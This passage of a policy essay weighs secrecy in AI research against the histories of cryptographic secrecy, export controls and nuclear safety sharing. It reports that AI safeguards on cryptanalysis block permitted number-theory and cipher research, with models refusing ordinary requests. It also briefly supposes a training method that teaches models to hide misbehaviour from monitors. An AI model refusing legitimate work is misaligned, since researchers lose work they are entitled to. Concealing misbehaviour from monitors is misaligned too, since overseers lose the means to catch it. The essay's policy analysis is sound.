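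Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the secret would not last because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts some secrecy but not a pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes between disclosing a discovery carefully and slowing discovery itself. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement, which suggests fairly clearly that they would like to resume work.

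How long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many others are looking for it. Suppose n other groups are capable of finding a weakness, and each has a chance p of finding it in any month, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them has found it after t months is

(1 − p)^(nt).

Suppose p is 5 percent, an invented value, and t is 7 months, roughly the time from December 2026 until Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own ciphers. The probability that the secret survives is then about 70 percent with one other capable group, 34 percent with three, and 3 percent with ten. The real odds are probably worse than a constant p implies, because models keep improving and everyone has learned from the warnings roughly where to look. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been at a briefing,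 advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk.

Withholding a finding can still be worthwhile at those odds, since even a few months' delay helps people who are replacing their ciphers. A pause in research is harder to defend, because it makes an American laboratory less likely to find the next weakness first and warn people, without making a foreign laboratory less likely to find it. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If the same gap held for codebreaking, the pause would have used up two-thirds of the American lead. The gap may not hold, because a general lag is weak evidence about one branch of mathematics and American laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

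Soghoian's objection also assumes that foreign laboratories will try. Chinese companies could well decide to, or their government could tell them to, and they would not have to announce what they found. American engineers might then learn of a weakness only after someone had used it.

### Control through the model

A company that runs an AI model can stop its customers from using it for cryptography, a kind of control that the government did not have over a mathematician's pencil and paper in 1978. On December 8, Anthropic extended its safeguards to cover new or improved ways of breaking widely used ciphers, in a notice titled *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. Under the terms quoted in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), customers may no longer use Claude to develop such methods or to solve the mathematical problems that a cipher's security relies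 on. The ban includes customers whom Anthropic has already vetted for security work.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions on its Opus models. Few of Claude's users are cryptographers, so the rate among cryptographers could be higher. The company admits that the safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new ciphers and research in number theory and computational complexity. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, had already heard from colleagues that leading models were refusing ordinary research requests that the same models would have helped with a few weeks earlier.

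He fears that the NSA could get, without a new law or a court case, what it failed to get in earlier decades. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while small ones and universities go without. He also expects some academics to leave for Europe and others to join AI laboratories and do research that they could not publish. The day his essay appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving certain dangerous capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

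Grubbs has an obvious interest in keeping his tools, and most of his predictions are about years still to come. But his argument also applies to AI safety. Researchers outside the companies often need a leading model to generate attacks on safeguards, search for flaws in a training method or write experimental code. A company could stop much of this work by changing what its model will answer, without restricting any papers. Researchers could get around such limits by using open-weight models, but many of the strongest are Chinese. A rule meant to keep American research from China could therefore leave American academics relying on Chinese models.

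The proposed clearances would be a more familiar kind of control, though according to Reuters, governments have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One source said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and bar them from reading it. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or give the most important research to Americans. If officials treated alignment methods this way, an AI laboratory would face the same choice for many of its staff.

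### How far the comparison holds for AI safety

| | Cryptography, 1977–2000 | AI codebreaking, 2026 | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do it | A handful, then hundreds around the world | Three American companies that are publicly known | Many for open models, few for the strongest closed ones |
| What it needs | Paper and an ordinary computer | Leading models and a lot of computing power | Anything from one small model to the internals of the largest |
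| Who does it | Mostly universities | Mostly companies | Universities, nonprofits, institutes and companies |
| Attack or defence | Both, but the disputes were mostly about new ciphers | Attacks on ciphers in use | Mostly defence, with some attacks such as jailbreaks |

The pause of 2026 is a useful precedent for only part of safety research, because it concerns attacks. A new jailbreak is like a weakness in a cipher, because there is little reason to keep either secret once the developer has fixed the flaw. An alignment method is more like a new cipher, because a rival benefits from using it and no repair makes it harmless to publish. A government that wants to withhold such a method therefore has no clear point at which to stop. The NSA faced the same problem when it tried, and failed, to hold back ciphers in the 1970s.

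The history of cryptography suggests that a state would struggle to control published safety research. The government never managed to recall a cipher that was already public, and its attempts to stop authors from publishing mostly brought them attention. A university team that tests an alignment method on open-weight models is in much the same position as Hellman's students, but has better legal protection. Officials could refuse to fund the work or persuade a company to withhold its models, but they could do little to suppress a finished paper.

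An unpublished method inside a company is easier to control. The company owns it, its employees have signed confidentiality agreements, and the government can pressure a few executives, who have more to lose than a professor did in 1981. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several others without announcing it. A request from the NSA to such a company is formally voluntary, but the company has reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

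The sixteen years that IBM kept its secret are a poor guide to how long an AI company could keep one. AI researchers often change employers and take with them tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and find hard to write down. Many laboratories also work on the same problems. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method about four months later. Everyone wanted that capability, but fewer rivals would be spending money to find a safety method, so a company might keep one secret for longer.

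This is a problem for the case for secrecy. Withholding a safety method gains the country very little if rivals would soon discover it anyway. If they would not, their systems may go for years without a protection that could have prevented an accident.

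## What secrecy cost the people it was meant to protect

When a country withholds a protection, some of the people who go without it live in that country. The best evidence of the resulting harm comes from cryptography and computer security, where researchers later measured how weak the unprotected systems were. The benefits of withholding are harder to measure because intelligence agencies rarely reveal whose messages they read.

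### Differential cryptanalysis and other people's ciphers

IBM's team built the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that outsiders did not yet know. DES encrypts 64 bits of text at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of the text with part of the secret key using XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then looks up the results in eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Following one message through all this is hopeless, because the unknown key changes the input to every S-box. The difference between two messages is easier to follow, because the key cancels out:

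(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

That leaves the S-boxes, which produce some differences more often than others. There are 16 possible output differences, but when two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, the outputs differ by 0010 a quarter of the time. The attacker links likely differences like this one into a chain that runs through the rounds, gets the victim's machine to encrypt an enormous number of message pairs, and works out the key from the pairs that match the chain.

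The team chose S-boxes that make every such chain unlikely. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, calculates that the best chain holds for two rounds with probability 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. It has to hold for twelve rounds, so the attack requires roughly 234^6, or 1.6 × 10^14, messages of the attacker's choosing, which amount to more than a million gigabytes of text.

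Designers who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis took no precautions against it. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, tried the attack on DES, altered versions of DES and several newer designs.

| Design | Effort needed to break it |
|---|---|
| DES | About 10^14 chosen messages |
| DES with its S-boxes in a certain different order | About 3 × 10^11 chosen messages |
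| Khafre with 16 rounds, a fast cipher | About 1,500 encryptions, within an hour on a personal computer |
| FEAL-8, a cipher for small processors | About 128 chosen messages |
| GDES, a faster version of DES | 6 encryptions, in under 0.2 seconds |
| Two-pass Snefru, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint | Three minutes on a personal computer to find two messages with the same fingerprint |

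FEAL's designers, at the Japanese company NTT, had described it as better than DES in several respects. When Biham and Shamir broke it, NTT added more rounds, but the two researchers could still break versions with up to 31 rounds faster than by trying every key. The designer of GDES had thought it was as secure as DES. People who wanted to improve DES could also weaken it, even by changing a single entry in one S-box, and those who knew why were not allowed to tell them.

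The silence also reduced trust in DES. The NSA had advised IBM, and neither would explain the S-boxes, so many people suspected a trapdoor that let the agency read everything. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to show that the designers had been hiding a strength of the cipher, but by then the suspicion was more than fifteen years old.

IBM may have lost some useful criticism as well. Coppersmith describes linear cryptanalysis, an attack Mitsuru Matsui had just developed that needed less text than differential cryptanalysis. A stricter rule for the S-boxes would have made the cipher more resistant to it, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the team had not used that rule. Outsiders might have noticed the gap if IBM had published its design rules in 1977. But Hellman, Merkle and others had worked out several of the rules from the S-boxes by 1976, and Matsui's attack still did not appear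 until the 1990s, so publication might not have helped.

There is a serious case that the secrecy was worth it. American users of DES were protected from the attack all along, while foreign governments that designed their own ciphers probably were not. Coppersmith says the attack worked on many ciphers and that the team feared publication would harm national security and the American lead in cryptography. If the NSA used it to read even one important foreign cipher for sixteen years, the agency may have considered FEAL's weakness a small harm by comparison. Several of the weak designs dated only from the late 1980s, so their users were exposed for a few years at most. The public cannot check how much intelligence was gained, and the people who could check had no reason to consider NTT's losses.

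An AI laboratory could easily end up in IBM's position. It might discover that a common training method teaches models to hide misbehaviour from their monitors, fix its own training and tell nobody. Other developers would go on using the method, and their tests would miss the problem because the developers wouldn't know to look for it. The same could happen if a laboratory found that a popular interpretability tool gives false readings and kept that to itself. Outside checking would be slower than it was for ciphers, because an attack on a cipher either produces the key or doesn't, whereas evidence that a training method has failed is usually open to argument.

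The comparison with ciphers fails because a badly aligned foreign model may harm Americans, whereas a weak foreign cipher mostly harms its users and lets the NSA read their messages. In the condition for publishing, Δp × H > L + M, H is the harm at home from a failure abroad, which was close to zero for ciphers and may be large for AI. The NSA's best reason for secrecy, that it gained from foreign mistakes, therefore doesn't apply to a method that prevents accidents, though it may apply to one that mainly makes a rival's weapons easier to control.

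### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ hardly used the public-key cryptography that its mathematicians had invented in secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis recalls that the armed forces found secret keys difficult to manage in the 1960s. In 1970 he proved that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but his proof relied on impossibly large tables. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had just joined the agency, took one evening to find a practical method that was nearly the same as RSA. In the earlier example, RSA encrypts the message 4 as 4^3 mod 33, which is 31. Cocks's method would compute 4^33 mod 33, which is also 31. Malcolm Williamson soon added a way for two people to agree on a key in public, the method that Diffie and Hellman later published.

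In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks suggests that being new helped him, because he didn't realise how many of his colleagues had already failed. GCHQ shared his idea with allied agencies but decided it was too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and still been slow, and the whole purpose was to save money on distributing keys. Cocks thinks the decision was right at the time, so secrecy explains only part of why the inventors made so little of their invention.

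Secrecy kept public-key encryption from people who would find more uses for it. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writes that digital signatures never occurred to the British. A digital signature proves who sent a message, and computers check them when installing software updates. Schneier also says the British did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys, but Ellis, who worked on the invention, says he started with that problem. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, admitted in his 2016 MIT speech, *Front doors and strong locks*, that the agency had not been "instinctively keen to share" with academics. He said the method became powerful because brilliant researchers, working in secret and in public, came together with the companies building the internet.

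Outsiders had to rediscover everything, and Cocks learned of RSA from *Scientific American* over lunch. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the NSA, describes an evening in 1982 when Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked how he had come to invent the idea. Ellis, still bound to secrecy, had already denied being a cryptographer, and two of the people who understood the subject best spent the evening avoiding it.

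The public lost less than the story suggests. The delay was at most about six years, from Ellis's proof to Diffie and Hellman's paper. Few people had a computer then, and public-key cryptography became indispensable only with the web in the 1990s. The duplicated work was also inexpensive, since it needed only a handful of researchers and few materials.

GCHQ's reasons for secrecy were defensible. Ellis argued that cryptography, unlike other sciences, is worth most when potential adversaries know least about it. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler warned that better commercial products would make foreign messages harder to read, and that "the technical advantage which we now enjoy" would erode as others learned. If GCHQ had published in 1973, that erosion might have begun a few years earlier. Bomgardner concludes that the NSA continued to do its job successfully after the secret was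 out. That is reassuring, although an article honouring Diffie was unlikely to dwell on the agency's losses. GCHQ has since become more open. Hannigan says it released a failed design for a protocol meant to resist quantum computers so that other researchers could learn from it.

A laboratory could easily shelve an alignment method, as GCHQ shelved Cocks's idea. The method might double the cost of running a model, although a hospital would gladly pay that price, or computing may be far cheaper in five years. If the method works on open-weight models, outsiders will probably rediscover it, and secrecy causes a delay and some wasted work. Nobody can count on rediscovery to limit the damage when an interpretability finding depends on the inside of a closed model. Diffie and Hellman didn't need access to anything GCHQ owned, but an outsider cannot rediscover a warning sign in the internal activity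 of a model that only its developer can inspect.

### Export-grade keys and the attacks of 2015

The American encryption controls of the 1990s left a weakness in ordinary web software that outlasted the rules by fifteen years. *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green on his blog Cryptography Engineering, explains how. When Netscape was designing SSL, the protocol that protected web connections and later became TLS, products for export could use RSA keys of at most 512 bits. American websites therefore had to support both strong and weak encryption. Netscape had the browser send a list of the methods it supported, including weak "export-grade" ones, and the server choose the best one they shared.

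The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but many website operators never switched the export-grade methods off. Modern browsers had stopped asking for them, so hardly anyone worried. In March 2015 researchers in France and elsewhere announced FREAK, an attack that worked like this:

1. The browser asks a website for an ordinary RSA connection.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, changes the request to ask for export-grade RSA.
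3. The server sends back a 512-bit key with a valid signature.
4. The browser has a bug that makes it accept the short key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the key, reads everything the browser sends and can change what comes back.

Factoring a 512-bit key took about 7.5 hours on rented computers and cost $104. Common server software made one export-grade key when it started and used it until someone restarted the server, so an attacker could factor the key once and then break into many connections, instead of spending hours on each.

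Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for vulnerable servers. When the attack was announced, 36.7 percent of the some 14 million servers with certificates that browsers trust, or about 5 million, still accepted export-grade RSA. The share was 26.3 percent among all servers offering encrypted web pages and 9.6 percent among the million most popular domains. The vulnerable American sites included those of the White House, the tax service and the NSA. Green's colleagues demonstrated the attack on the NSA's site by altering its front page as it appeared in a vulnerable browser.

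A week later, only 6.5 percent of servers with trusted certificates were still vulnerable. Most of the servers originally exposed belonged to a few large hosting networks, which could change thousands of sites at once. Repair was slower among the million most popular domains, where the share had fallen only to 8.5 percent.

Logjam, which followed that spring, used export-grade Diffie–Hellman, a way of agreeing on a key that relies on a large prime number. This time the flaw was in the protocol. The server's signature on its reply did not cover which method it had chosen, so an attacker could pass off an export-grade reply as an ordinary one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper on the attack, found that two 512-bit primes accounted for more than 92 percent of the vulnerable servers. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds. The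 attack worked on 8.4 percent of encrypted sites among the top million domains and on 3.4 percent of all servers with trusted certificates.

Green concludes that deliberately weakening encryption is never worth it. His evidence shows the harm it did, but he can't weigh that harm against the value of the foreign messages the NSA read in the 1990s. The controls were also not the only cause of FREAK in 2015. The attack needed a browser bug too, and operators had had fifteen years to delete an obsolete setting. Still, officials who approved 512-bit keys for foreigners in the 1990s presumably didn't expect to expose visitors to the White House's website in 2015, and they would have had trouble taking such harm into account.

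AI companies could similarly leave weak versions in use. If export rules covered a new safeguard, a company might sell foreign customers a model with the old safeguard and keep both versions running. An attacker might then find a way to send American requests to the weaker model. This is still hypothetical, since the June 2026 order cut off access to models and did not require weaker ones. A company that hosts its own models can also retire a version for everyone at once, which was not possible on the web in 2015 and is not possible with open weights. In interpretability, a developer with only an outdated tool for detecting deception may trust a clean reading and skip tests it would otherwise have run.

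### Spyware rules that caught security researchers

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, some 40 countries agree on which weapons and related technologies to put under export control, and each country then writes the list into its own law. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists showed that repressive governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes how human rights groups pressed European governments to act. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the list as a category.

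Covington's *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism* (2018) quotes the definition of intrusion software. The term covered software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, that also did something further, such as extracting data or making a program run instructions from outside. The members controlled the products and technical knowledge for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, but not the software itself, since that would have made criminals of people who carried an infected laptop across a border.

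This definition covers spyware, but also much of what researchers write to protect people from it. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in a Korean company's phone. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short program that gets past the phone's protections and runs her own code. Explaining to the company how the program works could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software, and so might need a licence. Posting the same explanation online, where criminals could also read it, would not need one, because the controls exempted published information. The rule therefore burdened private warnings, which give companies time to fix their products, more than public ones.

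Katie Moussouris, a security specialist formerly at Microsoft, told the Internet Governance Project that the definition included the basic components of all vulnerability research. Just Security added that rules covering spyware such as FinFisher were hard to write without also covering programs that update themselves. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) gives the example of Metasploit, a standard toolkit companies use to test their own defences. A security researcher's blog, ADD / XOR / ROL (2015), warned that governments could stop researchers from sharing attack tools they had found on hacked computers, and that the open research community could split along national lines.

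Some companies changed their behavior before any court or regulator had interpreted the controls. In 2015 HP withdrew as sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was worried about Japan's version of them. Researchers at the contest win prizes for breaking into phones, and the makers then learn how to fix the flaws. VUPEN, a French firm that sold undisclosed flaws to governments, limited its sales to approved agencies in approved countries. It also seems to have considered moving to a country outside the Arrangement.

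The strongest evidence that the controls did some good is that VUPEN responded by turning customers away, since campaigners wanted fewer such tools to reach repressive governments. The controls would have achieved little if the firm had moved abroad and sold to whomever it liked. Members later exempted defensive work but kept the controls on spyware, which suggests that they could have had the benefit without most of the harm.

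That took four years. The US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the rule in May 2015. It received a large number of objections from companies and civil society, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*, and did not put the proposal into force. American negotiators failed to get the controls deleted, but then won narrower changes with the help of Moussouris and other technical experts. In December 2017, CyberScoop reported, the members agreed that people exchanging information to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack would not need a licence. They also defined both activities. In The Hill, Moussouris wrote that the group wanted to avoid disrupting the internet's defences.

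Even the corrected text needs a lot of explanation. When the United States finally adopted its own version, BIS (2022) published guidance with at least 30 questions. One is whether a company may send security-testing software to private customers in certain countries to help them protect themselves. A large company can have a lawyer read the answers, but a student who has found a bug may decide not to report it.

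This caution would easily carry over to AI safety. A rule against exporting "methods for defeating AI safeguards" would sound reasonable but would cover most research on jailbreaks. China's proposed licence requirement for AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities has a similar problem, because defenders use those methods as much as attackers do. Foreign researchers at American laboratories have even more reason to be careful, since a mistake could mean losing their visas as well as paying a fine.

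Most alignment and interpretability research, however, does not involve building an attack. Hackers and testers may use the same program, so the Wassenaar members eventually had to base their exemption on what people were using it for. Officials who want to restrict jailbreaks could include such an exemption from the start, covering reports to the developer. An exemption for alignment methods would be harder to write, because the worry is that a method makes a rival's systems more capable, which may happen even if everyone who shares it only wants to prevent accidents.

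## Sharing nuclear weapon safety with rivals and allies

The United States has several times had to decide whether to help another country make its nuclear weapons safer. It told the Soviet Union about one important device in 1962, gave France hints in the 1970s and helped Russia a great deal after 1991, but it mostly refused to help China and Pakistan. These decisions are a closer parallel than the history of cryptography to the choice of whether to share alignment methods, because an accident with a rival's bomb could kill Americans.

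### Locks and accident safety

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. The soldiers who look after the weapon do not hold the code. If the president orders the weapon's use, they receive the code and enter it through a control unit. Only the right code closes a switch and completes a circuit that the weapon needs for arming.

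The first PALs, in the early 1960s, were fairly simple electromechanical switches. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours. Later locks shut down after a few wrong attempts. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows five attempts, for example, the thief's chance of opening it is 5 in a million.

A thief could also try to wire around the switch, so designers moved the lock deeper into the weapon. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) quotes a designer who thought bypassing a PAL should be as hard as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. A deeper lock protects the weapon better, but an engineer can hardly explain how to install one without revealing a good deal about the bomb.

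PALs guard against unauthorised use of a weapon, while other features guard against fires, crashes and lightning. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) recounts that early designers relied on untested assumptions, for example that a short circuit would turn a weapon into a dud. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. Neither exploded, but engineers realised that a bomb falling out of a broken aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose. Later tests showed that heat and damage could let stray electricity reach the circuits that charge the weapon for firing.

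Modern American warheads keep the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that blocks electrical energy. A switch called a stronglink lets energy through only when it receives a distinctive pattern of long and short pulses, which lightning is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon also cannot detonate without a part called a weaklink, which is designed to fail in a fire or crash before the barrier does. The Pentagon requires the chance of a nuclear detonation to be no more than one in a million per accident.

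A weapon is "one-point safe" if an accidental explosion starting at any single point in the high explosive that sets off its nuclear reaction will almost certainly produce no significant nuclear yield. Designers can also make such an accident less likely by using insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by shock or heat. It is heavier and bulkier than ordinary high explosive, so some American weapons don't use it.

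### Why help an enemy

Allies were the original reason for PALs. In December 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress. He saw allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with one young American sentry to stop anyone from taking off without permission. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in NATO in June 1962. His science adviser wrote in a supporting memorandum that the locks would "certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces holding the weapons" (quoted in Bellovin, 1997, a message to a cryptography mailing list).

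The same reasoning applies to an enemy's weapons. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have destroyed an American city, and an accidental explosion at a Soviet base might have looked like the start of an attack. In the earlier condition for publishing, Δp × H > L + M, the harm at home (H) was enormous, and L and M looked small because a lock does not increase a bomb's power or range.

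A rival may not want the lock, though. The Pentagon's "always/never rule" requires that a weapon always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it could also block an authorized launch if an attack killed the people who hold the codes. American commanders had this worry too. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had for years set the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles to zeros. The Air Force has disputed this. If Blair was right, a military can install a lock and still not be protected by it.

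### Ding's explanation

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology with rival states in some cases but not others. The intensity of the rivalry does not explain the pattern well. Americans told Moscow about permissive action links (PALs) within two months of the Cuban missile crisis, but shared little about warhead safety with Beijing in the calmer 1990s.

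Ding argued that the difficulty of sharing a safety technology depends on its complexity. One country can share the idea for a simple device, and the other's engineers can build it themselves. A complex device has to fit a particular weapon, and much of what the engineers need is tacit knowledge, such as which parts tend to fail and how to tell whether a test result is meaningful. Sharing that knowledge takes long contact, which gives each side more chances to learn secrets about the other's weapons. Ding therefore expected complex transfers to succeed only where scientists from the two countries had built up enough trust to manage that risk.

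He compared four cases in which the United States was the possible supplier: the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan around the time of the September 11 attacks. Keeping the supplier the same makes differences in the technology and in relations between the scientists easier to see. The Soviet transfer was simple and needed little trust. The Russian transfer was complex and succeeded through close ties between the weapons laboratories. The ties with China and Pakistan were too weak for the technology under discussion.

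Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and the standard for success differed between them. In 1962 Americans only had to make information available, while in Russia they had to change how people stored and moved warheads.

### A speech to Moscow and hints to Paris

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave a speech at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He described the new locks in general terms and made clear that the United States would welcome similar Soviet precautions. Anyone in Moscow could read the speech. It contained no circuit diagrams, but a competent weapons engineer hardly needed them to put a coded switch in an arming circuit.

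The Soviet Union later had its own coded blocks. It is hard to say how much the speech contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers. But the United States lost almost nothing by the disclosure, so even a small chance of helping justified it.

American law limited what weapons scientists could tell France, an ally that already had the bomb. Richard Ullman's *The Covert French Connection* (1989) describes how they got around this. From the early 1970s, under what officials called "negative guidance", French scientists explained what they were working on and Americans told them whether they were on the right track. The Americans could say they had not handed over a design, since they were only reacting to French ones.

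Such hints can convey a lot. A yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions can pick out one option among

2^10 = 1,024.

The method required the French to know enough to ask good questions, which is one reason it suited an advanced programme better than a new one. It was also hard to confine to safety. The help Ullman described extended to missiles and warhead design, and an official who approved hints about preventing accidents might have struggled to stop there.

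### Russia after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new countries, and Russia could barely pay the people guarding them. The United States helped Russia protect its warheads through the Nunn–Lugar programme, and Russia did not have to show anyone the inside of a warhead to receive this help. The programme supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, equipment to make railway wagons safer and gear for responding to accidents.

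Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited his laboratory's Russian counterpart in 1992. The United States and Russia set up the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange in 1994, and it ran for more than a decade. Experts from both countries' weapons laboratories worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed in advance what they could discuss, and kept to procedures and general techniques rather than particular designs.

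Ding sees Russia as evidence that trust between scientists makes complex transfers possible, but other conditions also helped. Russia urgently needed help, and Americans were very worried that someone would steal a bomb. The Soviet Union had also carried out 715 nuclear tests, so the Americans had less reason to fear giving Russia a shortcut than they would have had with an inexperienced programme.

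### China and the Cox Report

China asked for PALs in the early 1980s. According to Hecker (2026), *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Agnew had left Los Alamos by then and visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts gave him free access to the base and asked him to take their request to Washington. The Energy Department refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

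The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason for the United States not to share nuclear weapon safety technology with China. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had done so in 1964. American secrecy law was probably the greater obstacle, since it restricts information about weapon design regardless of who receives it.

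Twelve years later, in a May 1994 white paper for the Energy Department, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently still lacked one-point safety and insensitive explosive. They guessed that Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

That October, Hecker took four colleagues to China's main weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), in Mianyang. His hosts were especially interested in working on weapon safety and security. He recommended that subject to Washington as one of four to start with, alongside basic science, civilian uses for weapons laboratories and control of nuclear material.

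The State Department approved exchanges with China only on non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised them, and many in Washington worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese help to Pakistan's and North Korea's weapons programmes. The largest project was a week-long demonstration of equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. By then, about four years into the programme, the two countries had barely started to discuss warhead safety.

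Meanwhile, a committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. In October 1998 it extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents showing that China knew details of the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. In its classified report, finished in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

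In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

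A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that espionage had given China basic design information on several American warheads and had probably sped up its work on nuclear weapons. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to make a separate assessment of the value of contacts between the laboratories, because these contacts might help with the safety and control of weapons.

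That advice had no effect. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the American laboratories. When China's weapons scientists wanted to resume in 2003, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw them, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get the Bush administration to agree. It accepted "legal" but not "beneficial", which would have contradicted the Cox report. Hu Side, the CAEP's former director, told Hecker that Qian insisted on the letter because many Chinese people had believed the report and concluded that their country's celebrated bomb designers were thieves.

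The Cox Report shows how rivalry can end safety sharing for reasons that have little to do with safety. The inquiry began with satellites, and Hecker gives no evidence that the exchanges had leaked the W-88 design. How much sharing of warhead safety the report prevented is less clear, because American agencies had already kept that subject out of the programme. They therefore share the blame with Cox. Hecker had wanted to add warhead safety once the safer projects had built trust, so he naturally thinks more highly of the exchanges than their opponents did.

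China also improved its warheads without American help. In 1994, its scientists told Hecker's group that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China claimed that its last test, in July 1996, demonstrated a device with insensitive explosive. But the same series of tests also gave it smaller, lighter warheads, which later allowed it to put several on one missile. The American refusal to share safety methods therefore didn't stop China from getting them, and it gave Chinese scientists another argument for testing.

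China's weapons laboratories also began working with Russia's in the early 1990s, and a Chinese letter of June 2020 described that cooperation as continuing. Hecker found that it dealt mainly with weapons-related science and seldom with the security and safety that had interested the Americans.

Civilian cooperation lasted longer. American laboratories helped secure radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and in 2016 China and the United States opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Hecker believes some of these security practices reached China's military sites through its civilian institutes. In July 2026 the centre hosted an unofficial meeting of Chinese and American experts, but NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that helped organise it, says strategic competition has "derailed official engagement".

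### Pakistan after 2001

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might steal a weapon or that the government might fall. In November 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million over six years to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles, equipment for detecting nuclear material and training for Pakistani staff.

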